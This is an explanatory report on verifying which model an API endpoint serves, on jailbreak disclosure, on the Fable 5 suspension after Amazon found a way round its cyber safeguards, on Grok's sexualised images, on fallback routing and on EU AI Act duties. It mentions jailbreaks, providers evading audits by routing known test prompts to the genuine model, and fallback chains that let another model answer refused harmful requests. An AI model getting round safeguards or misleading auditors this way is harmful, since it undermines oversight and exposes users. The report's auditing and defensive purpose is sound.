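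When one model drafts a report and another reviews it, the share of reports that go out with dangerous errors depends on whether the two models fail on the same material. Suppose the drafter puts a dangerous error in 5% of its drafts, and the reviewer, tested separately, misses 10% of dangerous errors. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5% of reports go out with a dangerous error, but if the reviewer misses every dangerous error the drafter makes, 5% do. Only testing the two together can show which figure is closer to the truth. Such a test would also show whether an instruction hidden in a source document can carry over into the draft and influence the reviewer.

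*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. Of the 24 endpoints tested from three services, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Scores for harmful output ranged from somewhat below the official model's to nearly twice as high. Some of these differences may come from unstable service. The study also left out documented channels such as Azure OpenAI, so it is not evidence that the large cloud platforms substitute models. But anyone who had tested a model's safety through these resellers could have wrongly concluded that it was safer, or less safe, than it really was.

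### Comparing two endpoints from outside

Customers can check an endpoint without the provider's help by comparing its answers with those of a reference copy of the model that they trust. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single mismatch doesn't show that the endpoint differs from the reference. The customer has to collect many answers from each and decide whether both sets could have come from the same model.

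Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard two-sample test. They measured the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character. The test then calculates

```
D = S(reference, reference) + S(platform, platform) − 2 × S(reference, platform)
```

where S is the average similarity between two different answers from the sources in brackets. If the endpoints behave identically, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and D is close to zero. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

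To check whether D is too large to be due to chance, the tester can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate D, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that produce a D at least as large as the original. In simulations with ten answers to each of about 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had altered the model.

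In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine providers, all serving Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at full precision and at the commonly used 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and several of Amazon's failed, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, which did not see the results before publication. The audits cost less than $1 each.

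These results describe services as they were more than two years ago. They also don't show that any provider had swapped in another model, since compression or different software can also cause a failure. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

### A worked example

Suppose the software company wants to check the DeepSeek model that sorts its mail. DeepSeek publishes the weights, so the company can run a reference copy on rented servers, with the same settings it uses on Bedrock. It picks three ambiguous messages, such as "Water is coming through my kitchen ceiling", and asks for one letter, L for a leak or F for a flood. The messages need to be ambiguous because one that always gets the same letter from both copies can't help tell them apart. The company sends each message ten times to Bedrock and ten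 times to the reference copy, 60 requests in all, and decides in advance to act only if the p-value is below 1%.

The first message produces these invented results:

| Endpoint | L | F |
|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 8 | 2 |
| Bedrock | 3 | 7 |

With one-letter answers, the similarity of a pair is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Ten answers make 45 pairs. In the reference set 29 of these match, or 0.644, and in the Bedrock set 24 match, or 0.533. Of the 100 pairs with one answer from each endpoint, 38 match. So

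```
D = 0.644 + 0.533 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.42
```

If the company repeatedly shuffles the 20 answers into two random sets of ten, it gets a D at least this large about 7% of the time. That p-value is suggestive but doesn't meet the 1% rule. If the other two messages produce the same counts, and the company averages D over all three and shuffles within each message, the p-value falls to about 0.3% and the endpoint fails the test.

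The company would then know that the endpoints answer differently, but not why. It should first check for differences in temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are), precision or the system prompt, and ask AWS about other possible causes. Whatever the cause, the company can no longer assume that safety results from the reference copy apply to Bedrock, so it should repeat the tests there.

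A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure. If Bedrock sent one request in ten to another model that always answered F, the expected share of L answers to the first message would fall only from 80% to 72%. Ten answers are too few to detect that drop reliably. The test also uses harmless messages, so an endpoint whose only fault was a missing content filter would still pass.

### Partial substitution and close relatives

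Cai and colleagues tried several checks against providers who might want to avoid detection. Asking a model for its name was unreliable, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different one. Programs trained to recognise a model's style were right only about half the time when distinguishing compressed versions from the originals. The two-sample test also did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed model. Log probabilities were the strongest signal available from software, but a provider can stop supplying them. The provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, which is a reason to test with ordinary claims messages instead.

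Honest providers cause a different problem, because they choose their own settings and often don't document them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated the two-sample test to tolerate such differences. In the paper's main comparison, the recalibrated test never detected a provider that replaced 10% of answers. The paper's own method scores how unlikely each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first corrects for a general shift and then counts the answers that still look very unlikely.

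With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it rarely flagged any of the 26 endpoints that served the claimed model. The previous release of the same model was the hardest substitute to detect, with detection rates from 0% to 69% depending on the setting. This is a serious safety limitation because two releases of one model can differ considerably in how well they resist attacks. The method also missed heavily compressed models when the answers were short. It needs the claimed model's weights, so the software company could use it for DeepSeek's model but not for Claude.

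Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, offer a test that also works for closed models, provided the customer has an endpoint it trusts as a reference. They ask for random digits or letters, which language models produce with characteristic biases. Some answers are "tells", meaning that the claimed model would almost never give them. If a share ε of requests goes to a substitute, and the substitute produces a tell with probability q, the number of requests needed to see at least one tell with probability 1 − δ is

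```
m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)
```

If 10% of requests go to a substitute model, and half of that model's responses contain a sign of the substitution, a customer needs 60 test queries to reduce the risk of missing it to 5%. When the claimed model also produces such signs fairly often, the number of queries needed grows much faster as the substituted share shrinks.

In a trial with 17 models, 80 requests were enough to detect a 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of honest cases. That excludes 54 of the 272 possible pairs, many of them closely related models, which were too hard to tell apart. The test can also be too sensitive for a buyer's purposes. When the researchers compared providers of one open-weight model, the test distinguished 14 of 15 pairs, apparently because of compression and differences in software.

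For Claude and the OpenAI model, the software company can compare Bedrock with the developer's own service. A match would suggest that both serve the same model, but not that it is the version described in the system card. Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the most promising way to verify which model is being served. These are protected areas of a chip that can prove which software and weights they are running. In a test with a small Llama model and 64 simultaneous requests, using them reduced output by less than 3%. But the platform has to offer them, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the developer has to publish a fingerprint of the weights it tested. The proof would not cover any filter, prompt or router that runs elsewhere, so the software company would still have to test the assistant as policyholders use it.

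## What happens when a fault is found in a supplier's model

Suppose the software company's tests show that one way of hiding text in an estimate fools the OpenAI model almost every time. Only OpenAI can fix this weakness in the model itself. Other businesses that use the model remain at risk until someone tells them about it.

### Reporting a fault

Ordinary software has an established procedure for handling security flaws. A researcher who finds one tells the maker privately, allows a few months for a repair and then publishes. Since 1988 the coordination centre CERT/CC has taken such reports and arranged repairs among the companies affected. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that AI has no equivalent. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI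 exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak and got only an automated reply.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement. It is unclear whether those researchers may tell a second developer that the same jailbreak works on its model. In a product like the claims assistant, one developer could therefore repair its model while the other does not learn of the problem. Anthropic has since opened a less restrictive programme for cyberattack-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, which requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly permits researchers to tell other developers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which benefits from being free to publish, but the restrictive terms the article quotes are the developers'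 own.

The software company's discovery would probably fit none of these programmes. Anthropic considers fraud outside the scope of its cybersecurity safeguards, and a doctored estimate is fraud. The company would probably have to report it through ordinary customer support at OpenAI or AWS.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to grade each jailbreak and notify all affected developers and governments at once, under a temporary embargo. That would fix the problem of a jailbreak being reported to one developer but not to another whose model it also affects. But vendors and their customers would presumably learn of the fault only when the embargo ended.

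### The withdrawal of Fable 5

A cloud platform may find a fault in a model it is already selling. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and AWS began selling it the same day. Within days, Amazon's researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, which means Amazon was still testing the model after putting it on sale.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. AWS then told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable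 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the AWS notice, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* confirms it. Other Claude models stayed available.

Accounts of how Amazon's finding led to the order rely mostly on unnamed sources. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call Amazon had scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day, adding that other developers' models were also a concern.

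Other reports differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes calls from Amazon and at least five other companies to officials. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Amazon did not volunteer its warning. Amazon's public statement says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

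The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and did not explain the threat. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for this is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

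The fault may not have been the only cause of the shutdown. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. A customer who judged only the quality of Anthropic's safeguards could not have predicted the shutdown.

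Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and earned money from selling Claude, so it had reasons to keep quiet, but it also trains competing models. Although its researchers' access and expertise made it a useful tester, there seems to have been no rule about whom it should tell, or in what order. Herrera and Nolan describe no warning to Bedrock customers before the shutdown. AWS had a good reason not to publish the method, but it could have told customers that a problem existed.

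Several kinds of company can remove a model from a customer's product, as the table shows. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, and LLM Gateway passes requests to models from many developers. The details come from GitHub (2026) and LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*.

| Who acted | What they did | Who lost Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Required a licence for access by foreign nationals | In practice, everyone |
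| Anthropic | Disabled the model and asked resellers to do the same | Customers on every sales route |
| AWS | Revoked access at Anthropic's request | Bedrock customers in all regions |
| GitHub | Suspended the model throughout Copilot | Copilot users |
| LLM Gateway, in a separate case | Removed the model over "a usage-policy matter" with Anthropic | Its own customers, including those it served through Bedrock |
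| A Copilot customer's administrator | Can leave the model off, which is the default | That customer's staff |

LLM Gateway's customers lost access to Claude through both Anthropic and AWS at once. AWS is little help as a backup when the problem lies with Anthropic or with the intermediary.

### The dispute over severity

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, could produce the same results. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), more than 100 technology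 and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban and denied that there was any real risk.

Many of these critics wanted to use the models themselves, but the government published little to support its view. Sacks called the party that found the fault a highly credible partner, and an unnamed source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". Four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether other models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). Two weeks after the order, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the fault's severity as contested.

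Anthropic's comparison, the best public evidence, suggests that the fault was minor. But it covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more determined attacker might have got further with the same method. Anthropic was also judging its own product when it said that the method exposed none of Mythos's special abilities.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) and scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would probably have been rated at or near CJS-0.

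A shared scale would give Amazon and Anthropic a better basis for arguing about severity than verbal descriptions. But the score depends on what the finder tried, so a powerful method tested only on easy tasks could look harmless. The draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise a score but never lower it.

### When and on what terms the models returned

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to the letter reported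 in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). It also offered government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, but it made no matching promise to the vendors that build products on Claude.

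Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and Anthropic said the cloud platforms would follow "as quickly as possible". An engineer who tested it on Amazon Bedrock that day got an answer through the older interface, but the newer one returned a message that the model did not exist in any of the five regions tested (Classmethod, *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). A vendor's product that relied on the newer interface could therefore have remained broken after the model's return was announced.

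The restored service also differed slightly from the original. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the method Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, particularly in routine coding. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of Vercel, another reseller of model access, that the model was the same and only the classifiers had changed. Version pinning would therefore not have kept a product's behaviour the same, because it fixes the model but leaves the developer free to change the classifiers.

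### Grok and the cloud platforms

Six months earlier, cloud companies had responded much less to a fault that caused far more visible harm. In late 2025 and January 2026, people used xAI's Grok on the social network X to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported on the international reaction. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had generated three million explicit images, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

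xAI and X made the changes that followed. They first limited the image tool to paying users, which an expert quoted by Fortune (2026) called "a blunt instrument". By mid-January X had announced restrictions in places where such images are illegal (SiliconANGLE (2026)). Michigan's attorney general demanded that xAI disable the capability and remove existing images (Michigan Attorney General (2026)). Three US senators pressed Apple and Google to remove the Grok and X apps from their app stores.

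| Company | Connection with xAI | Known response in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Has sold Grok models on Azure since May 2025 | No public action or statement has come to light |
| Google | Supplies infrastructure to xAI; runs an app store | Did not comment to The Atlantic |
| Oracle | Supplies infrastructure to xAI | Did not comment to The Atlantic |

The information in the Google and Oracle rows comes from The Verge Today's *All's quiet on the xAI investor front*, which summarises The Atlantic's inquiries. Either company could have put pressure on xAI privately while saying nothing to the magazine.

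Microsoft had a reasonable argument for keeping Grok in its Azure catalogue. The first Grok models it added were Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft Adds Musk’s Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI’s Disapproval*). These are text models, and the images came from a tool on X. Microsoft had also added its own safeguards to the Azure version (Windows Report, *Microsoft Brings Grok 3 AI to Azure with Guardrails and Enterprise Controls*). Withdrawing Grok from Azure would have put commercial pressure on xAI but would not have removed the tool from X.

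But a company using Grok through Azure would still have wanted to know whether the fault affected its product, and it could have learned this from a short notice. AWS gave its customers such a notice in June, telling them which Claude models the shutdown did not affect.

Microsoft had been more cautious before selling Grok 4. In August 2025 it restricted the model to a private preview after internal attack tests that one unnamed source called "very ugly" (Dataconomy (2025)). A platform can delay a launch quietly, but withdrawing a model breaks its customers' products, which may explain why Microsoft held Grok 4 back but took no known action in January. In June AWS acted because Anthropic, which was under a government order, asked it to. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but they give customers little reason to expect a platform to withdraw a partner's model on its own initiative.

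### Fallback

When a model becomes unavailable, a product that uses it can stop working or fall back to a different model. Both probably happened in June, when access to Fable 5 was lost. Netlify's *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) warned that requests to Fable 5 would fail until access returned. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) says new requests "quietly fell back", though it is a weaker source than the companies' own notices.

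Suppose Fable 5 had been drafting the claims assistant's letters. If the software company had switched to Claude Opus 4.8, it would have kept the same developer but got a less capable model with different refusals and data retention rules. If it had switched to the OpenAI model that calculates payments, the same model would have calculated the payments and explained them to policyholders, with no second model that might catch a mistake. Either choice might have been fine, but the company's tests of the original combination would no longer have applied to the product.

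Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guidance, advises companies to check their customer commitments, data rules and validation procedures before they switch models, and to record which substitute they used and when. It also tells them to check for automatic routing and aliases (names that point to whichever version is current), because a product may call a model that nobody deliberately chose. This is good advice, but hard to follow at short notice. A vendor can do most of the work beforehand by testing the substitute in the finished product and deciding what the assistant may do while using it. The insurer might, for example, require staff to approve every payment until the usual model returns.

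Fallback also happens when nothing has broken. AWS explained that, from its launch, Fable 5 passed harmful requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health to Opus 4.8. The new classifier flags more harmless requests, so Opus now answers some requests that Fable would have answered in early June. Anthropic says it notifies users when this happens, but in the claims assistant the notice would presumably reach the software company's program rather than the insurer. AWS charges Opus prices for these requests, so the bill gives a rough count of them.

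Sending a risky request to a weaker model from the same developer is a reasonable precaution, since the weaker model can do less harm. Vercel's gateway allows a less cautious approach, in which a customer lists several models and the gateway tries the others in order if Anthropic refuses a request to Fable 5. This helps when the refusal was a mistake, but it also means another model may answer a harmful request that Anthropic was right to refuse.

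If the attack success rates of the listed models are *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one model fulfils a harmful request is

```
1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)
```

Suppose three models wrongly answer 1%, 5% and 20% of harmful requests, and a product passes each refused request to the next model. If the models fail independently, about 25% of harmful requests will be answered. The figure is lower if they tend to fail on the same requests, but it can never be below 20%, the rate of the weakest model. Vendors should therefore use a fallback list for outages but treat a safety refusal as final, or send it to a person.

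Smaller faults can also prompt a change of model. On 16 July, Copilot users had trouble with Fable 5 for about four and a half hours, and at the worst point 31% of requests failed. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) attributes the failures to an unnamed "upstream model provider" and suggests choosing another model or "Auto", which lets GitHub choose. A second upstream fault followed two weeks later (GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026)). Such incidents are far more common than export-control orders, so they probably cause more unplanned model changes.

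### Whether several vendors reduce the risk

Having a second supplier is the usual protection against losing the first, but it helps only if the second supplier's model can do the same job. Only two models went offline in June, so a product that could already run on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 could have continued that evening.

In the claims assistant, each model does a different job. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being unavailable on a given day, independently of the others. If the assistant needs all three, the chance that it stops is

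```
1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%
```

which is three times the risk with one model. If any of the three could do all the work, the chance of losing them all would be one in a million. The same three contracts can therefore make the product less reliable or much more reliable, depending on how the software company has built it. Even the second design would fail if Bedrock did, because the company buys all three models there.

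The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the models fail for unrelated reasons. In the same month as the Fable 5 shutdown, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A company that planned to replace Anthropic's newest model with OpenAI's newest could have been unable to use either. An official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration before release, so the most capable models may well become unavailable together. Older models are safer backups for that situation, though they may have weaker safeguards.

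Switching to another developer's model may not remove the fault. According to Anthropic, GPT-5.5 could produce the same results that had alarmed officials about Fable 5. Some jailbreaks also work on several developers' models, so a customer who switches because of one may find that the new model is vulnerable to it too.

Several of the insurer's suppliers may use the same model without the insurer knowing. Besides the claims assistant, it might buy fraud detection, customer service and legal review software from three other companies, all of which use Claude. George Gerchow, a security adviser quoted in IANS's *Anthropic Shuts Off Access to Flagship AI Models After U.S. Order* (2026), warned that when "five or six" software suppliers use the same model, a single suspension affects them all. IANS, a security research firm, says most organisations have not mapped these dependencies. It gives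 no survey figures, but the claim is plausible because a supplier's name and invoice rarely show which model its software uses.

The fallbacks can also overlap. If all four suppliers plan to switch from Claude to the same OpenAI model, the insurer will still depend on one developer after they switch, and that developer may suddenly have to handle requests diverted from many other companies too. The insurer needs to know each supplier's main model, its substitute and the platform that runs them. It should also ask who will tell it when any of these changes. In June, the official notices went from Anthropic to AWS and from AWS to its customers, so an insurer two steps away would have had to rely on its software supplier or the news. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents to regulators don't necessarily require them to tell the insurer, so it may have to write a duty to notify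 it, and a right to leave, into its contracts.

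## Which company the law makes responsible for safety

Some safety duties apply whatever the contracts say. The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on how companies in a supply chain divide these duties. California and New York have narrower laws for developers of the most capable models. Financial regulators hold a bank or insurer responsible no matter who supplied its technology. If the insurer and its policyholders are in Germany, the AI Act also covers the American and Chinese companies, because it applies to anyone who places a model or system on the EU market.

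### Roles in the EU AI Act

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, from an AI system, such as a finished chatbot or claims assistant. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text, includes these definitions:

- A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.
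- A downstream provider is the provider of a system that contains a model, whether its own or another company's.
- A distributor makes a system available in the EU without being its provider or importer.
- A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes.

| Company | Role in the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek | Providers of the models |
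| Amazon, as reseller of the models | No role that clearly fits |
| The software company | Provider of the assistant, and so a downstream provider |
| The insurer | Deployer |

An insurer that built its own assistant would be both provider and deployer.

Amazon's role is unclear because the definition of a distributor covers only systems, and Amazon sells access to models through Bedrock. The closest guidance is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). If one company develops a model and uploads it to a repository that another company hosts, the developer is the provider. By that reasoning, Anthropic remains the provider of Claude on Bedrock. But Amazon also runs the model and collects the fees, so the comparison isn't exact. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

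If Amazon's marketplace offered another company's finished system, Amazon would probably be a distributor. For a high-risk system, it would have to check for the CE mark (the provider's sign that the product meets EU rules), the declaration of conformity and the instructions. It would also have to stop selling the system if it had reason to believe the system broke the rules. The Act can therefore require more checks from a platform that sells a finished product than from one that sells the model inside it.

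### What a developer owes the companies that build on its model

Since August 2025, developers have had to give downstream providers documentation that lets them understand a model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. According to the European Commission, this documentation includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, technical specifications, integration instructions, and information about the training and testing data. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

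The developer must keep the results of its evaluations in a separate file and give that file, on request, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. The Act doesn't expressly entitle the software company to see it. The company could argue that documentation fails to explain the model's limitations if it leaves out a known vulnerability to hidden instructions. That seems a fair reading, but the Act doesn't say how detailed the documentation must be, and it protects trade secrets.

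A downstream provider that thinks a developer has broken these rules can complain to the AI Office. The insurer can't do this, and developers don't have to give it the documentation, because only companies that build systems have those rights. The insurer can still complain to a national authority, as anyone can.

The software company may get even less from DeepSeek. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer can't charge for access. The exemption is based on the idea that open models are already transparent, but published weights don't show a vendor how often a model follows instructions written in white text in a plumber's estimate.

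The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model and expects the documentation to stay current throughout that model's life. A vendor can therefore expect updated documentation when a version changes, but the Act doesn't clearly require the developer to warn customers beforehand.

### Models with systemic risk

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is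 an exception, but the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for one, because the risks still need managing.

The developer of such a model must also:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and the infrastructure it runs on from cyberattack

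These are the only duties in the Act that require a developer to run adversarial tests on its own general-purpose model. They concern risks to public health, security or society as a whole, so OpenAI could meet all of them without testing how its model handles doctored invoices.

If a developer has signed the Code of Practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, the Commission focuses on whether it follows the Code, and may treat this as a reason to reduce a fine. The Code doesn't bind developers that haven't signed, but they must show compliance by other means and may face more requests for information. Even for signatories, the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to formally approve them. The European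 Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) had described that approval as a way to give a code general validity. According to the guidelines, signatories to the safety chapter send their safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, so a vendor that wants to see a model report has to ask the developer.

### When a company downstream becomes a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without having trained a model or written a product from scratch. Some of the rules are in the Act, and others are only the Commission's interpretation of it.

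| What the company does | What it becomes the provider of | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute | The modified model | Commission guidelines, as an indicative test |
| Builds a model into a product for the EU after the developer clearly excluded the EU market | The original model | Commission guidelines |
| Puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market | That system | The Act, Article 25 |
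| Substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk | That system | The Act, Article 25 |
| Changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk | That system | The Act, Article 25 |

Few companies will cross the one-third threshold. Suppose the software company retrains an open model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of old claims letters. A common estimate of the compute is

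```
6 × parameters × training tokens
= 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10⁸)
= 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations
```

If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²². The retraining uses nearly 800 times less compute than that. For a model with systemic risk, the substitute threshold is a hundred times higher.

A company that crossed the threshold would normally have to document only its modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company would take on the full systemic-risk duties for the modified model. A vendor that retrains a closed model through the developer's own service may not count as the modifier, because the developer still controls the weights.

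Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to safety. A short round of retraining can weaken a model's refusals using far less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines' underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still act in such a case, which a vendor that relied only on the one-third figure might not expect.

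The rule on excluded markets could affect an ordinary vendor more severely. If a developer's licence clearly rules out use in the EU, but the software company builds the model into the assistant it sells to the German insurer, the Commission would treat the software company as the model's provider. The company would then have to publish a summary of training data it has probably never seen. Checking each licence for such an exclusion is a simple precaution.

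The other three rules depend on whether a system is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims, so the claims assistant is probably outside it. If the software company also sells a tool for pricing health insurance, an insurer that puts its own brand on the tool becomes its provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. An insurer that adapts the claims assistant to price health insurance becomes the provider of the adapted system. In both cases the software company must help the insurer with documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

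A vendor that replaces one model with another may also face new duties if the change is a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A vendor that includes its backup model in that assessment would have a good argument that switching to it was planned. The Act has no specific rule for a developer that updates a model inside another company's high-risk product.

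For high-risk systems, the Act also requires a written agreement between the provider and any company that supplies a model, service or component. It must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine. The duty probably applies to Amazon, even though Amazon has no clear role as a reseller of models. Open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. If the pricing tool used DeepSeek's model through Bedrock, Amazon would arguably be the supplier, but it may not have the information about DeepSeek's training that the agreement is meant to provide.

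### What applies now

The amended Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for models new to the EU market from that date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers; the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from older systems |
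| 2 August 2027 | Duties of model providers, for models on the EU market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as health insurance pricing |
| 2 August 2028 | Most duties for high-risk AI covered by certain EU product-safety laws |

The Commission can now demand documents, test models, require safety measures and request the withdrawal of a model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In August, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported that the AI Office still preferred to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and might turn to its formal powers if those failed. The firm mentioned no formal use of the powers in their first weeks. The article that lets the Commission request a model's withdrawal doesn't require it to warn companies whose products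 use the model.

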